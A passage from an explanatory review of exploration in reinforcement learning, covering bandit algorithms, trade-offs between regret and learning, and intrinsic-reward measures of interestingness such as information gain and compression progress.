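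Thompson sampling needs no bonus or schedule. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes it as a common approximation to the full Bayesian plan, which requires too much computation. Statisticians and computer scientists mostly ignored it for decades. According to Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, the first proof that its regret is logarithmic came in 2012. Russo and colleagues report that companies including Google, Microsoft, LinkedIn and Netflix had used it by 2017.

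Thompson sampling remains an approximation, partly because it ignores how many rounds are left. With one round left and B untried, the Thompson agent still pulls B 40% of the time, even though A has the higher expected payout.

### Directed and random exploration

Epsilon-greedy uses random exploration, in which noise makes the agent deviate from its best guess regardless of what it knows about the alternatives. UCB1 uses directed exploration, in which the agent favours actions because it is uncertain about them. Given the same history, an epsilon-greedy agent may act differently on different occasions, whereas a UCB1 agent always takes the same action unless there is a tie.

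Russo and colleagues compare epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling on an example with three arms. The agent has tried the first two arms a thousand times each, with 600 successes from the first and 400 from the second. It has tried the third only five times, with two successes. The second arm is almost certainly worse than the first, so trying it again is wasteful, but the third might well be the best. Epsilon-greedy explores the second and third arms with equal probability. Thompson sampling picks the three arms with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. It combines random and directed exploration, because it picks each arm at random with a probability that depends on the agent's uncertainty.

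Directed exploration can also fail if the rule mismeasures the benefit of learning. An agent using the knowledge-gradient rule scores each arm by its expected payout plus the number of rounds left times the improvement that one more result would bring to the agent's next decision. Take again the known arm that pays half the time, and suppose the agent gives the unknown arm a 20% probability of being the good one, which pays 3/4 of the time. Two successes would raise the unknown arm's expected payout to 0.60, but one would raise it only to 0.46, still below the known arm's 0.5. The rule therefore puts the value of information at zero, and the agent never tries the unknown arm. As Russo and Van Roy point out, the agent's regret then grows in proportion to T, at 0.05 a round in this case. The full Bellman equation avoids this error because it also accounts for the combined effect of several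 results.

### Information-directed sampling

Thompson sampling and UCB-type rules have a different weakness. They pull only arms that might be the best. For example, an arm C might always give a reward of 0.4 and reveal B's exact chance of a reward. C can't be the best arm because A gives more, so an agent that knows this and follows either rule will never pull C.

Russo and Van Roy designed information-directed sampling partly to solve this problem. In each round the agent chooses the probabilities π of pulling each arm so as to minimise

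Ψ(π) = (expected regret this round)² / (expected information gain this round).

The regret is the expected shortfall in reward compared with pulling the best arm. The information gain is the expected fall in the agent's uncertainty about which arm is best, measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. The ratio is therefore in units of squared regret per bit, so an action with twice the regret must provide four times the information to be equally attractive.

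With only A and B available, the agent starts with 0.97 bits of uncertainty about which is better. Pulling A loses an expected 0.08 in reward compared with knowing which is better, and it yields no information, so its ratio is infinite. Pulling B loses 0.18 and yields 0.182 bits, for a ratio of 0.178. The agent does best to pull B 80% of the time and A otherwise, which lowers the ratio slightly to 0.175. If C is also available, pulling it loses 0.28 but yields all 0.97 bits, and the agent does best to pull C 40% of the time and A otherwise, for a ratio of 0.066.

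Squaring the regret in the ratio also makes it possible to bound total regret. If the ratio never exceeds Γ, the regret in a round that yields g bits is at most √(Γg). An agent that starts with H bits of uncertainty about which arm is best can't expect to gain more than H bits in total, however long it plays. The sum of the per-round limits over T rounds is greatest when the gains are spread evenly, so total regret is at most √(ΓHT).

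Information-directed sampling still weighs information against reward by a rule of thumb. The rule ignores the number of rounds remaining, so it can't match the planner's trade-off exactly. If C gave no reward, as in the previous section, the agent would not choose it in the first round, although a sufficiently patient planner would. Even so, in Russo and Van Roy's simulations, information-directed sampling beat UCB rules and Thompson sampling on standard bandits, where those rules already do well. Its main drawback is that the information gain can be hard to compute.

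### What the added term is for

Most of these rules have an identifiable part that produces exploration and can be removed. Setting ε to zero or deleting the square-root term from UCB1 leaves an agent that only exploits. In this limited sense, exploration is a separate component of the program, unlike in the Bellman equation, where the calculation itself accounts for the value of information.

But the component serves the same goal as the rest of the program. Regret measures only lost reward, not what the agent knows at the end. The UCB1 bonus affects which arm the agent pulls, but it is not part of the reward the agent receives. Auer and colleagues chose its size to keep regret low, and a designer who found that a smaller bonus earned more reward would have good reason to use it.

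The persistence test from the first section can mislead here. Epsilon-greedy, UCB1, Thompson sampling and information-directed sampling may all explore in the last round, when information is no longer useful, because their formulas leave out the horizon. Exploring then doesn't show whether information has terminal value. The other version of the test, in which B's chance lies somewhere between 0 and 0.5 and A's is 0.6, distinguishes these methods better. A Thompson agent with those beliefs never pulls B, because it never draws a value for B above 0.5. A UCB agent also stops pulling B if its designer caps B's score at 0.5. Epsilon-greedy keeps pulling B, but only through random choice.

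Rewarding the agent for every kind of information gives a different result. Russo and Van Roy describe a shop that repeatedly chooses which of n products to show a customer. The customer picks her favourite of those on display and leaves a rating, which is the shop's reward. Her favourite product is worth 1 to her, the next 1/2, the next 1/3 and so on, but the shop doesn't know the order. It can earn the maximum reward of 1 every time by showing all the products, without learning anything. An information-directed agent shows them all, since it already knows this is the best action.

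Suppose the agent instead maximises its reward plus λ times the information it gains about the customer's whole ranking. It shows everything once and learns her favourite. Then it removes that product to learn her second choice, removes that one to learn her third, and so on. With 1,000 products, λ = 0.2 and information measured with natural logarithms, it continues for 852 rounds and gives up about 846 units of reward to learn a ranking it doesn't need.

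## Pareto frontiers between earning and learning

The shop in the last example has two objectives, reward and information, and λ sets how much reward it will give up for each unit of information. With a lower λ, the shop would have earned more and learned less. When objectives conflict like this, there may be no policy that is best for both, but a designer can still rule some policies out.

Suppose a hospital has three designs for a drug trial. Design A loses an average of 10 recoveries among its patients and picks the wrong drug 5% of the time. Design B loses 20 recoveries and picks the wrong drug 1% of the time. Design C loses 25 recoveries and picks the wrong drug 3% of the time. B dominates C because it is better on both objectives. Neither A nor B dominates the other, so the choice between them depends on how much the hospital cares about each objective. A and B form the Pareto frontier,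 the set of outcomes in which one objective can't improve unless another gets worse.

Researchers have drawn frontiers between exploration and exploitation using several pairs of quantities as axes. A result about one pair often doesn't hold for another.

### Reward during a trial and the best arm after it

Cumulative regret counts what an agent loses while it learns, but sometimes only the final choice matters. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, give the example of a cosmetics company that tests several formulas for a cream before selling one. A poor formula does harm mainly if the company sells it. In a clinical trial for a severe disease, the patients are ill, so losses during the trial count too. A Go program that simulates games before each move is more like the cosmetics company, because simulating a bad move takes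 the same computing time as simulating a good one.

In this setting the agent pulls arms for n rounds and then recommends one. Its simple regret is the expected shortfall of that arm,

r(n) = μ* − E[μ_J],

where μ* is the best arm's average payout and μ_J is that of the recommended arm J. A stricter goal, best-arm identification, is to minimise the probability that J is not the best arm. The two measures differ most when several arms are nearly as good as the best. If two captions for a cartoon differ in popularity by 0.001, choosing the wrong one is a complete failure at best-arm identification but adds at most 0.001 to simple regret. Zhao, Stephens and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Simple Regret*, who tested their methods on data from cartoon caption contests, prefer simple regret partly for this reason.

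An agent that earns well also learns something about which arm is best. If it recommends each arm with a probability equal to that arm's share of the pulls, its simple regret is exactly its cumulative regret divided by n. But it could learn much more by earning less. Uniform sampling pulls every arm equally often and then recommends the one with the highest average. For K arms, Bubeck and colleagues show that its simple regret is at most

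Δ₁·e^(−Δ₁²n/K) + Δ₂·e^(−Δ₂²n/K) + …,

with one term for each worse arm and n a multiple of K. Take three arms that pay 1 with probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. After 3,000 pulls the bound is about 0.0000045, and after 6,000 it is about 0.0000000002. The price is a cumulative regret of 0.1 a round, or 300 over the first 3,000 rounds.

No rule with low cumulative regret can match this exponential rate in the long run. Suppose that on every set of arms that pay 1 or 0, a rule's cumulative regret is at most a constant times some function ε(n). Bubeck and colleagues prove that for any three or more arms with different chances of paying, none of them certain to pay, there is a constant D such that

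r(n) ≥ (Δ/2)·e^(−D·ε(n))

for at least one ordering of the arms, where Δ is the gap between the best arm and the next best. (The ordering matters because a rule that always recommends the first arm has no simple regret when that arm happens to be the best.) For UCB and other rules with logarithmic regret, ε(n) is ln n and the bound becomes (Δ/2)·n^(−D). Doubling the number of pulls then divides the bound by a fixed number, whereas with uniform sampling it roughly squares the exponential part.

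The proof relies on the chance that a good arm fails many times in a row. A rule with logarithmic regret on every bandit can pull an arm that never gives a reward only about c·ln n times, for some constant c. The same limit applies to a good arm that has failed every time so far. An arm that gives a reward with probability 0.6 fails c·ln n times in a row with probability 0.4^(c·ln n), which is about n^(−0.92c). If the worst arm has also failed every time, the agent cannot tell the best arm from the worst, and for some ordering of the arms it will often recommend the wrong one. Uniform sampling avoids this because it pulls every arm n/K times, and the chance that a good arm fails every time is exponentially small in n.

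UCB has an adjustable factor α that sets the size of its uncertainty bonus, and raising it moves the agent towards better identification. If the agent recommends the arm it has pulled most, Bubeck and colleagues bound its simple regret, for large enough n, by

K/(α − 1) × (n/K − 1)^(−2(α − 1)).

A larger α reduces the bound on simple regret but raises the bound on cumulative regret. With the same three arms, α = 2 and 30,000 pulls, the bound on simple regret is 3 × 10⁻⁸. Uniform sampling lowers it to about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, with a cumulative regret of 3,000. The second bound is far smaller, but both are so close to zero that the difference would have no practical value to a cosmetics company.

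The theorem applies as n grows with the arms held fixed. Bubeck and colleagues found that, over a moderate number of pulls, UCB can have lower simple regret than uniform sampling, which pulls clearly inferior arms as often as those close to the best. The conflict also nearly disappears when the rules are compared by their worst case over all sets of arms at a given n. Both guarantee a simple regret of roughly √(K/n), apart from logarithmic factors, and no rule can guarantee less than a constant times √(K/n).

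Even when only the final choice matters, a good trial takes into account which arms look promising. Sequential Halving divides its pulls equally among several stages and drops the worse half of the remaining arms after each one. With 64 arms and 3,840 pulls, it would pull every arm 10 times, then the 32 with the best results 20 times each, and so on until it pulls the last two 320 times each. Zhao and colleagues prove that its worst-case simple regret is close to the lowest possible. Although the rule is designed purely for learning, it increasingly pulls arms with high rewards because its goal is to identify the best arm.

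### One parameter that moves along the frontier

Zhong, Cheung and Tan (2021), in *Achieving the Pareto Frontier of Regret Minimization and Best Arm Identification*, put numbers on the conflict with best-arm identification. They imagine a drug company that can run 1,000 tests on 10 possible vaccines. It wants to find the best one while protecting the people in the tests. Suppose an algorithm's probability of choosing the wrong arm is at most e^(−φ)/4 on every set of L arms whose smallest gap is at least Δ and whose rewards lie in a range of width 1. Then on some such set its cumulative regret is at least

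φ × (L − 1)/(8Δ).

For 10 arms and a smallest gap of 0.1, this is 11.25φ. An algorithm that errs at most once in a thousand trials has φ = 5.5, so in the worst case it must lose at least 62 units of reward. Each further tenfold cut in the error probability adds 26 to this minimum.

No algorithm is therefore optimal for both goals. If the error probability falls exponentially with the number of rounds, φ and the regret both grow in proportion to that number. If the regret grows only logarithmically, φ can grow only logarithmically, and the error probability falls no faster than a power of the number of rounds.

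Zhong and colleagues also designed an algorithm, BoBW-lil'UCB, to move between these extremes. (BoBW stands for "best of both worlds", and "lil" for the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how far running averages stray.) The algorithm works like UCB1 but uses a different uncertainty bonus. After N pulls of an arm, the bonus is proportional to

√( ln( ln(β + (1 + ε)N) / γ ) / N ),

where β and ε are fixed constants. The parameter γ controls the trade-off. A larger γ shrinks every bonus, so the agent relies more on the averages and exploits more. A smaller γ enlarges the bonuses and makes the agent explore more.

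Over most of its range, the main part of the regret bound is proportional to ln(1/γ), while the bound on the error probability is nearly proportional to γ. Cutting γ to a tenth therefore adds a fixed amount to the regret bound and makes the error bound about ten times smaller, which is the same kind of trade-off as in the lower bound. When all the worse arms have the same gap, the upper and lower bounds on regret match apart from constants and a small extra term, so the algorithm is approximately on the frontier.

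These guarantees can require very long games. In one of the paper's examples, the best of 256 arms gives a reward 50% of the time and the others do so 45% of the time. After a million rounds, the result covers only values of γ between about 0.0000002 and 0.000014. After ten million rounds, the lower end has fallen to about 10⁻⁷².

The experiments used shorter games. Zhong and colleagues took the 22 films with at least 50,000 ratings in the MovieLens dataset and generated random ratings around each film's average. They did something similar with data on 109 compounds that inhibit the protein MAPKAPK5, where the task was to find the most effective compound. They ran 10,000 trials for each setting and compared their algorithm with UCB_α, an earlier method for the same two goals. Both chose the wrong arm in less than 1% of trials, but UCB_α took longer and had more regret. Zhong and colleagues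 acknowledge that the comparison can't be completely fair, because UCB_α continues until it reaches a required level of confidence, while their algorithm stops after a fixed number of rounds. In tests with 64 simulated arms, their algorithm's regret fell as γ rose, consistent with the theory.

A design on the frontier can sometimes improve a lot on one goal while giving up little on the other. *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments* (2024) studies the trade-off between an experiment's length and total regret across a whole population, including people treated after the experiment ends. Experimenters can again reach every point on the frontier by adjusting a single tuning parameter. In very large populations, they can make the experiment much shorter with a negligible increase in total regret.

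### Reward and precise estimates

An experimenter may need to know both which arm is better and by how much. A health service deciding whether a new drug is worth its price needs the size of the benefit. Estimating this requires many pulls of the worse arm, even after it's clear which arm is worse.

If two arms succeed with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, then after m pulls of the worse arm, the typical error in its average is 0.5/√m and the regret is 0.1m. Going from 100 pulls to 10,000 reduces the error from 0.05 to 0.005 but raises the regret from 10 to 1,000. The error times the square root of the regret is about 0.16 in both cases.

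Simchi-Levi and Wang (2023), in *Multi-armed Bandit Experimental Design*, showed that a relation of this kind limits every policy. The proof, in Simchi-Levi and Wang's *Online Appendix for “Multi-armed Bandit Experimental Design”*, considers two worlds that are identical except for a small difference in the worse arm's average. An agent can tell them apart only by pulling that arm, and each pull adds to its regret. For any policy and any method of estimation, there is therefore a bandit on which

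(estimation error) × √(cumulative regret)

is at least some constant, however many rounds the agent plays. A policy that keeps this product bounded on every bandit, ignoring logarithmic factors, is Pareto optimal.

Their own algorithm does this with a parameter α between 0 and 1, which is unrelated to UCB's α. Once the algorithm has classified an arm as worse, it still pulls that arm in round t with a probability proportional to 1/t^α. Over n rounds, this gives a regret of about n^(1−α) and an error of about n^(−(1−α)/2). With 10,000 rounds and constants ignored, α = 0 gives a regret of about 10,000 and an error of about 0.01, while α = 0.5 gives a regret of about 100 and an error of about 0.1.

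In one simulation, one arm's rewards lay between 0.6 and 1 and the other's between −1 and −0.6. Regret grew almost linearly when α was 0 and fell as α rose. UCB had less regret than any of these settings, but it has no guarantee of how accurately it estimates the difference between the arms. Across 1,000 runs, estimates of that difference varied more as α rose, and an ordinary randomised trial gave the most precise estimates.

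Later work extends this frontier to more complicated experiments. *Design-Based Bandits Under Network Interference* (2025) finds a similar conflict when one person's treatment affects other people's results, as it may on a social network. Estimates whose error shrinks like 1/√T then require regret that grows in proportion to T. In *Adaptive Combinatorial Experimental Design*, Xie, Cao and Xu (2026) consider an agent that chooses several actions at once, such as a video platform that combines several changes to its service. If the platform sees only the total watch time, it has to work out what each change contributed. If it sees a separate result for each change, the frontier moves, because its estimates become more accurate while regret stays of the same order.

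Estimating every arm's average accurately also requires a different kind of exploration from identifying the best arm. The best plan for estimation is to pull each arm in proportion to the standard deviation of its payouts, a rule known as Neyman allocation. Lin, Ham and Bojinov (2026), in *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling*, give the total squared error over N pulls as (σ₁ + … + σ_K)²/N under this rule and K(σ₁² + … + σ_K²)/N under uniform sampling. For two arms with standard deviations of 1 and 3 and 100 pulls, the errors are 0.16 and 0.20. Neyman allocation gives the noisier arm 75 of the 100 pulls even if it is obviously worse, in which case an agent trying only to identify the best arm would have stopped pulling it long before.

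Lin and colleagues then combine estimation error and regret in one objective and propose three policies for it. One recalculates the best division of pulls by numerical search at almost every step. The other two mix pulls from an existing reward-seeking algorithm, such as Thompson sampling, with pulls chosen for estimation, using a formula to set the proportions. As the number of rounds grows, all three improve at the same rate. The first generally performs best in simulations, but Lin and colleagues argue that the mixtures, which need less computation, are more practical for a company like Netflix that runs thousands of experiments a year.

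### Regret against one arm or another

In *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits*, Lattimore (2015) studied a frontier in which every axis measures reward. A company testing a new strategy may want to lose very little if its existing strategy turns out to be the best. Lattimore asked how much reward the company would give up for this protection if the new strategy is better.

Let R₁ be the agent's worst-case regret compared with always pulling arm 1, and R₂ its worst-case regret compared with always pulling arm 2. Over n rounds with two arms, the frontier is roughly

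R₁ × R₂ = n.

At n = 10,000, the agent can keep its worst-case regret to about 100 against each arm. To cut that to 10 against the existing strategy, it must accept about 1,000 against the new one.

A rough calculation shows where the product comes from. Suppose the company will accept a loss of at most B if the old strategy is better. If the new strategy is worse by d per round, the company can try it only B/d times. But if payouts have a standard deviation of about 1, it takes about 1/d² trials to detect a difference of d. When d is smaller than 1/B, the company can't run enough trials to detect the difference. The new strategy could therefore be better by nearly 1/B per round without the company finding out, and the company would forgo about n/B over n rounds. With B = 10, the company can miss an advantage of 0.1 per round, or 1,000 over 10,000 rounds.

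These figures show only the scale of the exchange, because Lattimore's theorem fixes the frontier only up to constant factors of 8 in one direction and 252 in the other. For a game of n = 10,000 rounds, the theorem guarantees only that a regret of 10 against one arm forces a regret of at least about 11 against the other. The result is stronger for long games. If the regret against one arm stays below a fixed limit however long the game lasts, the worst-case regret against every other arm must grow in proportion to n.

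Lattimore calls the results "elegant, but disappointing", because an agent that sees every arm's reward in each round, including those it didn't pull, can keep its regret against one favoured arm constant while adding little to its regret against the others. The increase is much larger in a bandit because the agent has to pull an arm to learn about it.

Lattimore's algorithm for reaching the frontier is a single upper-confidence rule that subtracts a handicap of Bᵢ/n from each arm i's score, where Bᵢ is the regret the designer is willing to accept relative to that arm. In the company's case, the handicap is 0.1 for the new strategy and 0.001 for the old one. The agent maximises reward throughout, and the designer's choice of handicaps determines the environments in which it does well.

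### Expected value and uncertainty

The frontiers so far compare whole policies, but researchers in Bayesian optimisation also draw a frontier for each individual choice. Bayesian optimisation searches for the highest point of a function that takes a lot of time or other resources to evaluate, such as a design's performance in a slow fluid-dynamics simulation. A statistical model estimates the function's expected value μ(x) at each untested point x, along with the uncertainty σ(x).

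De Ath, Everson and colleagues (2019), in *Greed is Good*, treat a point's expected value μ and its uncertainty σ as two objectives. A point is on the Pareto frontier if no other point is at least as high on both and higher on one. Upper confidence bound rules choose the point with the largest μ + wσ, for some positive weight w, so their choice is always on the frontier. Another popular rule, expected improvement, also always chooses a frontier point. It scores each point by the average amount by which its result would exceed the best value found so far, counting any shortfall as zero. A third rule, which maximises the probability of any improvement, can miss the frontier because once μ is above the current best, a larger σ makes improvement less likely.

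A weighted sum always picks a frontier point, but some frontier points are never its choice, whatever the weight. Consider three candidates:

| Candidate | Expected value μ | Uncertainty σ | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Q | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 + 0.4w |
| R | 0 | 1.0 | w |

No candidate dominates another, so all three are on the frontier. Q beats P only if w is above 1.5, and beats R only if w is below 0.67, so Q does not rank first at any weight. On a graph, Q lies below the straight line from P to R. If Q scored 0.6 on both objectives, it would lie above that line and rank first at any weight between 0.67 and 1.5.

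Expected improvement can't select the original Q either, because at least one of P and R always scores higher. A point halfway between P and R, with 0.5 on both objectives, would score higher than Q. Because expected improvement is convex, that halfway point can't score higher than both P and R. A designer who wants Q has to use another kind of rule, such as "take the highest expected value among points with an uncertainty of at least 0.3".

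The frontier alone doesn't determine which of its points to choose. De Ath and colleagues tested several rules, including one that picks a frontier point at random each time, on ten standard functions. On the two-dimensional Branin function, this random rule typically ended about 0.0017 from the optimum, while expected improvement ended within 0.000005. On the ten-dimensional gSobol function, the random rule did better. Always taking the highest expected value worked well on Branin but got stuck on the Cosines function. They recommend taking the highest expected value most of the time, with an occasional random choice, particularly when the function has many dimensions.

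Uncertainty is an objective here only in each individual choice. The goal of the whole search is to find the highest point, and σ is a convenient proxy for how much a test might help. One proof that upper confidence bounds eventually find the optimum requires w to increase during the search, which moves the agent along the frontier towards more uncertain points.

### Whether two objectives need two policies

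By definition, a single policy produces each attainable point on a frontier between policies, so these frontiers don't show that an agent needs separate policies for earning and learning. BoBW-lil'UCB reaches different points by changing γ in one formula. Xie and colleagues' algorithm tosses a weighted coin in each round to decide whether to choose a combination at random or follow a reward-seeking rule. This still counts as one policy, as does the engineer's switch between an explorer and an exploiter.

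Randomising can also fill dents like the one around Q when the axes measure expected outcomes of whole policies. An agent could toss a coin before the first round, then follow either a reward-seeking policy or a uniform one throughout. Its expected cumulative regret and expected simple regret would each be the average across the two policies. If all such mixtures are allowed, every point on the frontier maximises some weighted sum, though several points may tie for the same weight. A hospital might still reject the coin toss, because it wants good evidence from this trial and the toss might select the policy that produces poor evidence.

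Two axes may not even mean that the agent has two ultimate goals. Suppose a company tests two versions of a product over n rounds, then gives its recommended version to N later customers. Its total loss is

R(n) + N·r(n),

the cumulative regret of the trial plus N times its simple regret. This is a weighted sum of earning and learning, but both terms measure lost reward. The weight on learning is simply the number of people who will benefit from it. If the two versions succeed with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 and the company divides the trial equally between them, the bound given earlier for uniform sampling makes the best trial length about 200·ln(N/100). That is 921 rounds for 10,000 later customers and 1,842 for a million. With no later customers, the weight is zero and the company has no reason to learn which version is better.

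An agent's position on the frontier shows how much reward it gives up to learn, but not why it learns. If a designer weights learning more heavily than its effect on later reward could justify, learning becomes a separate objective. Someone watching only the trial couldn't distinguish this agent from one that maximizes reward and plans for many more customers after the trial.

Pareto optimality is also weak evidence that a policy is good. In the two-arm bandit, always pulling arm 1 has no regret against arm 1 and the largest possible regret against arm 2. Any policy that ever tries arm 2 has some regret against arm 1, so the policy that never explores is on Lattimore's frontier.

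When policies are compared across enough environments, Pareto optimality rules none of them out. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy gets at least as much reward in every environment and more in at least one. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that every policy meets this condition when an agent might face any environment a computer program could simulate. Suppose a new policy seems to improve on an old one. The two must act differently after some shared history. Some computable environment produces that history, then gives high reward forever if the agent takes the old policy's action and no reward if it takes the new policy's action. The new policy does worse there, so it doesn't dominate the old one. An agent that never explores and one that never stops exploring are therefore both Pareto optimal in this class, and choosing between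 them requires some view about which environments are likely.

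## How interestingness is measured and used to steer open-ended search

In a bandit problem, a result is useful if it helps the agent find the best arm or estimate an arm's reward. An agent with no fixed task can't judge results that way, so it needs another score to decide where to look next. One such score is interestingness, which measures how much the agent stands to learn from an object, state or task, given what it already knows. For example, a book that interests a new reader may bore someone who has just finished it.

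Designers usually turn the score into an intrinsic reward, which the agent computes itself. They can add this to the task's reward or use it alone. Researchers have proposed several formulas for it since about 1990, and the example of predicting a coin's tosses shows how they differ. The agent starts by treating every chance of heads from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and before each toss it gives a probability for heads.

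### Visit counts and state entropy

The simplest measure treats rare things as interesting. An agent might receive a bonus of

1/√N(s)

on its Nth visit to state s. If tossing the coin counts as visiting a state, the bonus is 1 for the first toss and 0.1 for the 101st. It would fall just as fast if the agent were rereading a difficult page that it still didn't understand, because it depends only on the number of visits.

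A related measure is the entropy of the agent's whole pattern of visits,

H(d) = −Σ d(s)·log₂ d(s),

where d(s) is the share of its time that the agent spends in state s. With four rooms, an agent that spends 70% of its time in one and 10% in each of the others scores 1.36 bits. Dividing its time equally gives the maximum of 2 bits. As Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) point out in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, an agent that maximises this entropy ends up visiting everything it can reach equally often, and then it stops learning.

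Both measures also need a rule for when two states are the same. A screen of random static with only 100 black or white pixels can show about 10³⁰ different pictures. An agent that counts exact pictures will practically never see one twice, so it collects the full bonus almost every time. The designer can group all these pictures as "static", but then the grouping largely determines what counts as new.

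### Prediction error and the noisy TV

Another approach is to treat whatever the agent predicts badly as interesting. If the agent gave probability p to what then happened, its prediction error is

−log₂ p

bits. On the first toss of the coin it gives heads a probability of 0.5, so its error is 1 bit whichever way the coin lands. Suppose the next hundred tosses come out roughly even. The agent now has good evidence that the coin is close to fair, but it still predicts heads with a probability of about 0.5, and its error is still about 1 bit. If prediction error is its reward, it can go on tossing the coin forever at full pay.

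An agent that seeks prediction error will keep watching a television that shows random static, because each picture is as unpredictable as the last. This is called the noisy-TV problem. Meanwhile, anything the agent can learn becomes less rewarding as it learns. If the agent reduces its error on a puzzle from 1 bit per move to 0.2, each flip of a fair coin, where the error stays at 1 bit, gives five times as much reward as a move in the puzzle.

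The measure fails because it combines two kinds of uncertainty. The agent becomes less uncertain about the coin's bias with every toss, but the outcome of each toss stays uncertain even to someone who knows the bias exactly.

### Information gain

Information gain separates the two by measuring how far an observation moves the agent's beliefs. If p(h) is the probability of hypothesis h before observation x, and p(h | x) its probability afterwards, the gain is

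Σ p(h | x)·log₂( p(h | x) / p(h) ),

which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new beliefs and the old. For the coin, the hypotheses are the possible biases, and an integral over them replaces the sum.

The average information gain from a toss is easier to calculate as the expected prediction error minus the error that would remain, on average, if the agent knew the bias. On the first toss, the expected error is 1 bit and the remaining error, averaged over every bias from 0 to 1, is 0.72 bits, so the toss yields 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits of information. After 50 heads and 50 tails, the agent is nearly sure that the bias is close to one half. The expected error is still 1 bit, but almost all of it is due to chance, so the next toss yields only 0.007 bits.

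| Score | First toss | Toss 101, after an even record |
|---|---|---|
| Visit-count bonus | 1 | 0.10 |
| Prediction error | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Information gain | 0.28 bits | 0.007 bits |

An agent that seeks information gain soon stops watching the coin, and it would stop watching the static for the same reason. Designers can't calculate the gain exactly for large neural networks, but they can approximate it by training several models and measuring how much their predictions differ. The predictions differ on things the models haven't yet learned. With enough data on pure noise, the models tend to settle on the same average prediction, and the differences shrink.

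However, the measure counts every bit equally. Suppose the agent has an unlimited bag of coins, each with its own unknown bias. The first toss of a coin yields 0.28 bits and the second yields 0.20, so the agent does better to toss each coin once and take out a new one. It can do this forever and collect only facts that are of no use to anybody, as the shop did when it paid to learn a customer's full ranking.

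### Learning progress and compression progress

Learning progress measures improvement at something the agent is trying to do:

learning progress = error before learning − error after learning.

If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the agent's average prediction error falls from 1 bit to 0.47 bits as it learns the bias, for total progress of 0.53 bits per toss. A fair coin gives no progress, because the agent's first guess of 0.5 was already the best possible. The agent's predictions even get slightly worse for a while. After one head, it predicts heads with a probability of 2/3, which raises its average error to 1.08 bits. The toss still gave the agent information, so progress and information gain can disagree.

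Learning progress depends on what the agent is trying to improve at, and it can keep the agent busy with trivial improvements. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that keeps rearranging silverware into slightly new configurations. Each arrangement is a task the agent can learn, so each gives some progress.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has worked on artificial curiosity since 1990, proposed a broader measure in the 2000s. An agent makes compression progress when it finds a shorter description of everything it has observed. The total length is

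bits to describe the model + bits to describe the data, given the model.

A thousand tosses of a coin that lands on one side 90% of the time take 1,000 bits to write out in full. An agent that has noticed the bias needs about 5 bits to state it precisely enough and about 469 more to encode the tosses, so it saves roughly 526 bits. With a fair coin, it saves nothing. Schmidhuber applied the idea to science, art, music and jokes.

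The total has to include the model, because otherwise an agent that memorised all the data would have a perfect description. Counting both parts also rewards finding connections between subjects. A table of tides and a table of the moon's positions can be described more briefly together than separately, so the second table can be interesting because it helps explain the first. But no program can find the shortest description of arbitrary data. A real agent can only measure progress by the best description it has found so far, and it may have missed a much better one.

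### Predicting progress before making it

Information gain, learning progress and compression progress all measure a change in what the agent knows. Herrmann and Schmidhuber object that an agent can't use them directly to choose what to explore, because they can mostly be measured only after the agent has done the work. For example, a student choosing among a thousand books can't read them all to find out which will teach her the most.

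The agent could work out the expected gain of 0.28 bits before tossing the coin, because the coin has two possible results and the agent has an exact prior. A neural network, however, generally has to train on a dataset to find out how much the data would improve it. It could be trained to predict its own progress, but Herrmann and Schmidhuber give several reasons why this is hard. A lesson stops being interesting once the network has learned it, so the correct predictions keep changing. Each example of progress may require a full training run. When the network trains on many examples at once, it is difficult to tell which of them helped.

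To find out when such predictions are possible at all, they studied an idealised case in which every object is a string of 0s and 1s. Let

K_r(x) = the length of the shortest program that outputs the string x within r steps.

A program with barely enough time to print the first million binary digits of π has to store them, which takes about a million bits. With more time, a much shorter program can calculate them instead. A graph of K_r(x) against r, called a complexity-runtime profile, therefore drops sharply at the point where there is enough time for the calculation. For a million random coin tosses, the graph almost certainly stays close to a million bits no matter how long the program can run. To measure what an object adds to an agent's existing knowledge, Herrmann and Schmidhuber join the object to the agent's compressed record of its past and study the profile of the two together.

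An explorer sees only the part of the profile that it has already paid for, and wants to know whether another drop lies ahead. The best clue turns out to be how long ago the last drop came. If g is the gap since then, the probability of a further drop is roughly

2^(−g),

apart from a correction factor that depends on the string's length. A gap of 10 reduces the probability to about a thousandth. An explorer should therefore stay with an object that has recently rewarded its effort and leave one that has given nothing for a long time.

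The gap is measured on a scale where level k stands for the longest time that any halting k-bit program can run, which grows faster than any computable function. Nobody could wait for even a moderate gap to pass, so the formula can't be used to predict how long a real machine would take.

The result also depends on the agent's prior over the objects it might meet, and Herrmann and Schmidhuber compare three priors. Under the length prior, the digits of the string are picked at random. Under the algorithmic prior, a program is picked at random and its output is the string, which makes patterned strings much more common. The speed prior also penalises programs that take a long time to run.

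If further effort could shorten the current description by at most 100 bits, any further shortening is about 99 times as likely under the algorithmic prior as under the length prior. When it happens, it shortens the description by an average of about 50 bits under the algorithmic prior and about 2 under the length prior. Under the speed prior, the probability of further shortening is close to zero, because the object was unlikely to need a slow program. As with arm B in the two-arm game, the prior helps determine when to give up.

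Herrmann and Schmidhuber checked the pattern on three very simple kinds of computer by running every program up to a certain size for up to 100,000 steps. They ran about 120 million programs on one, 34 million on another and 2.3 billion on the third. On all three, the longer it had been since the last progress, the less progress remained on average. The speed prior gave less pessimistic results than in the theory. These tests show that the pattern can appear within running times a real machine can reach, but they covered only the outputs of tiny programs, and no learning agent used the rule to choose what to study.

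For richer objects, the time since the last discovery may be too crude a guide to whether more will follow. Herrmann and Schmidhuber suggest that weather and living things offer new regularities at many levels, so a long record of past discoveries should still count as evidence of more to come, even after a pause. An agent may also recognise what kind of object it has met, and should then spend longer on a page that looks like a mathematical proof than on one that looks like noise.

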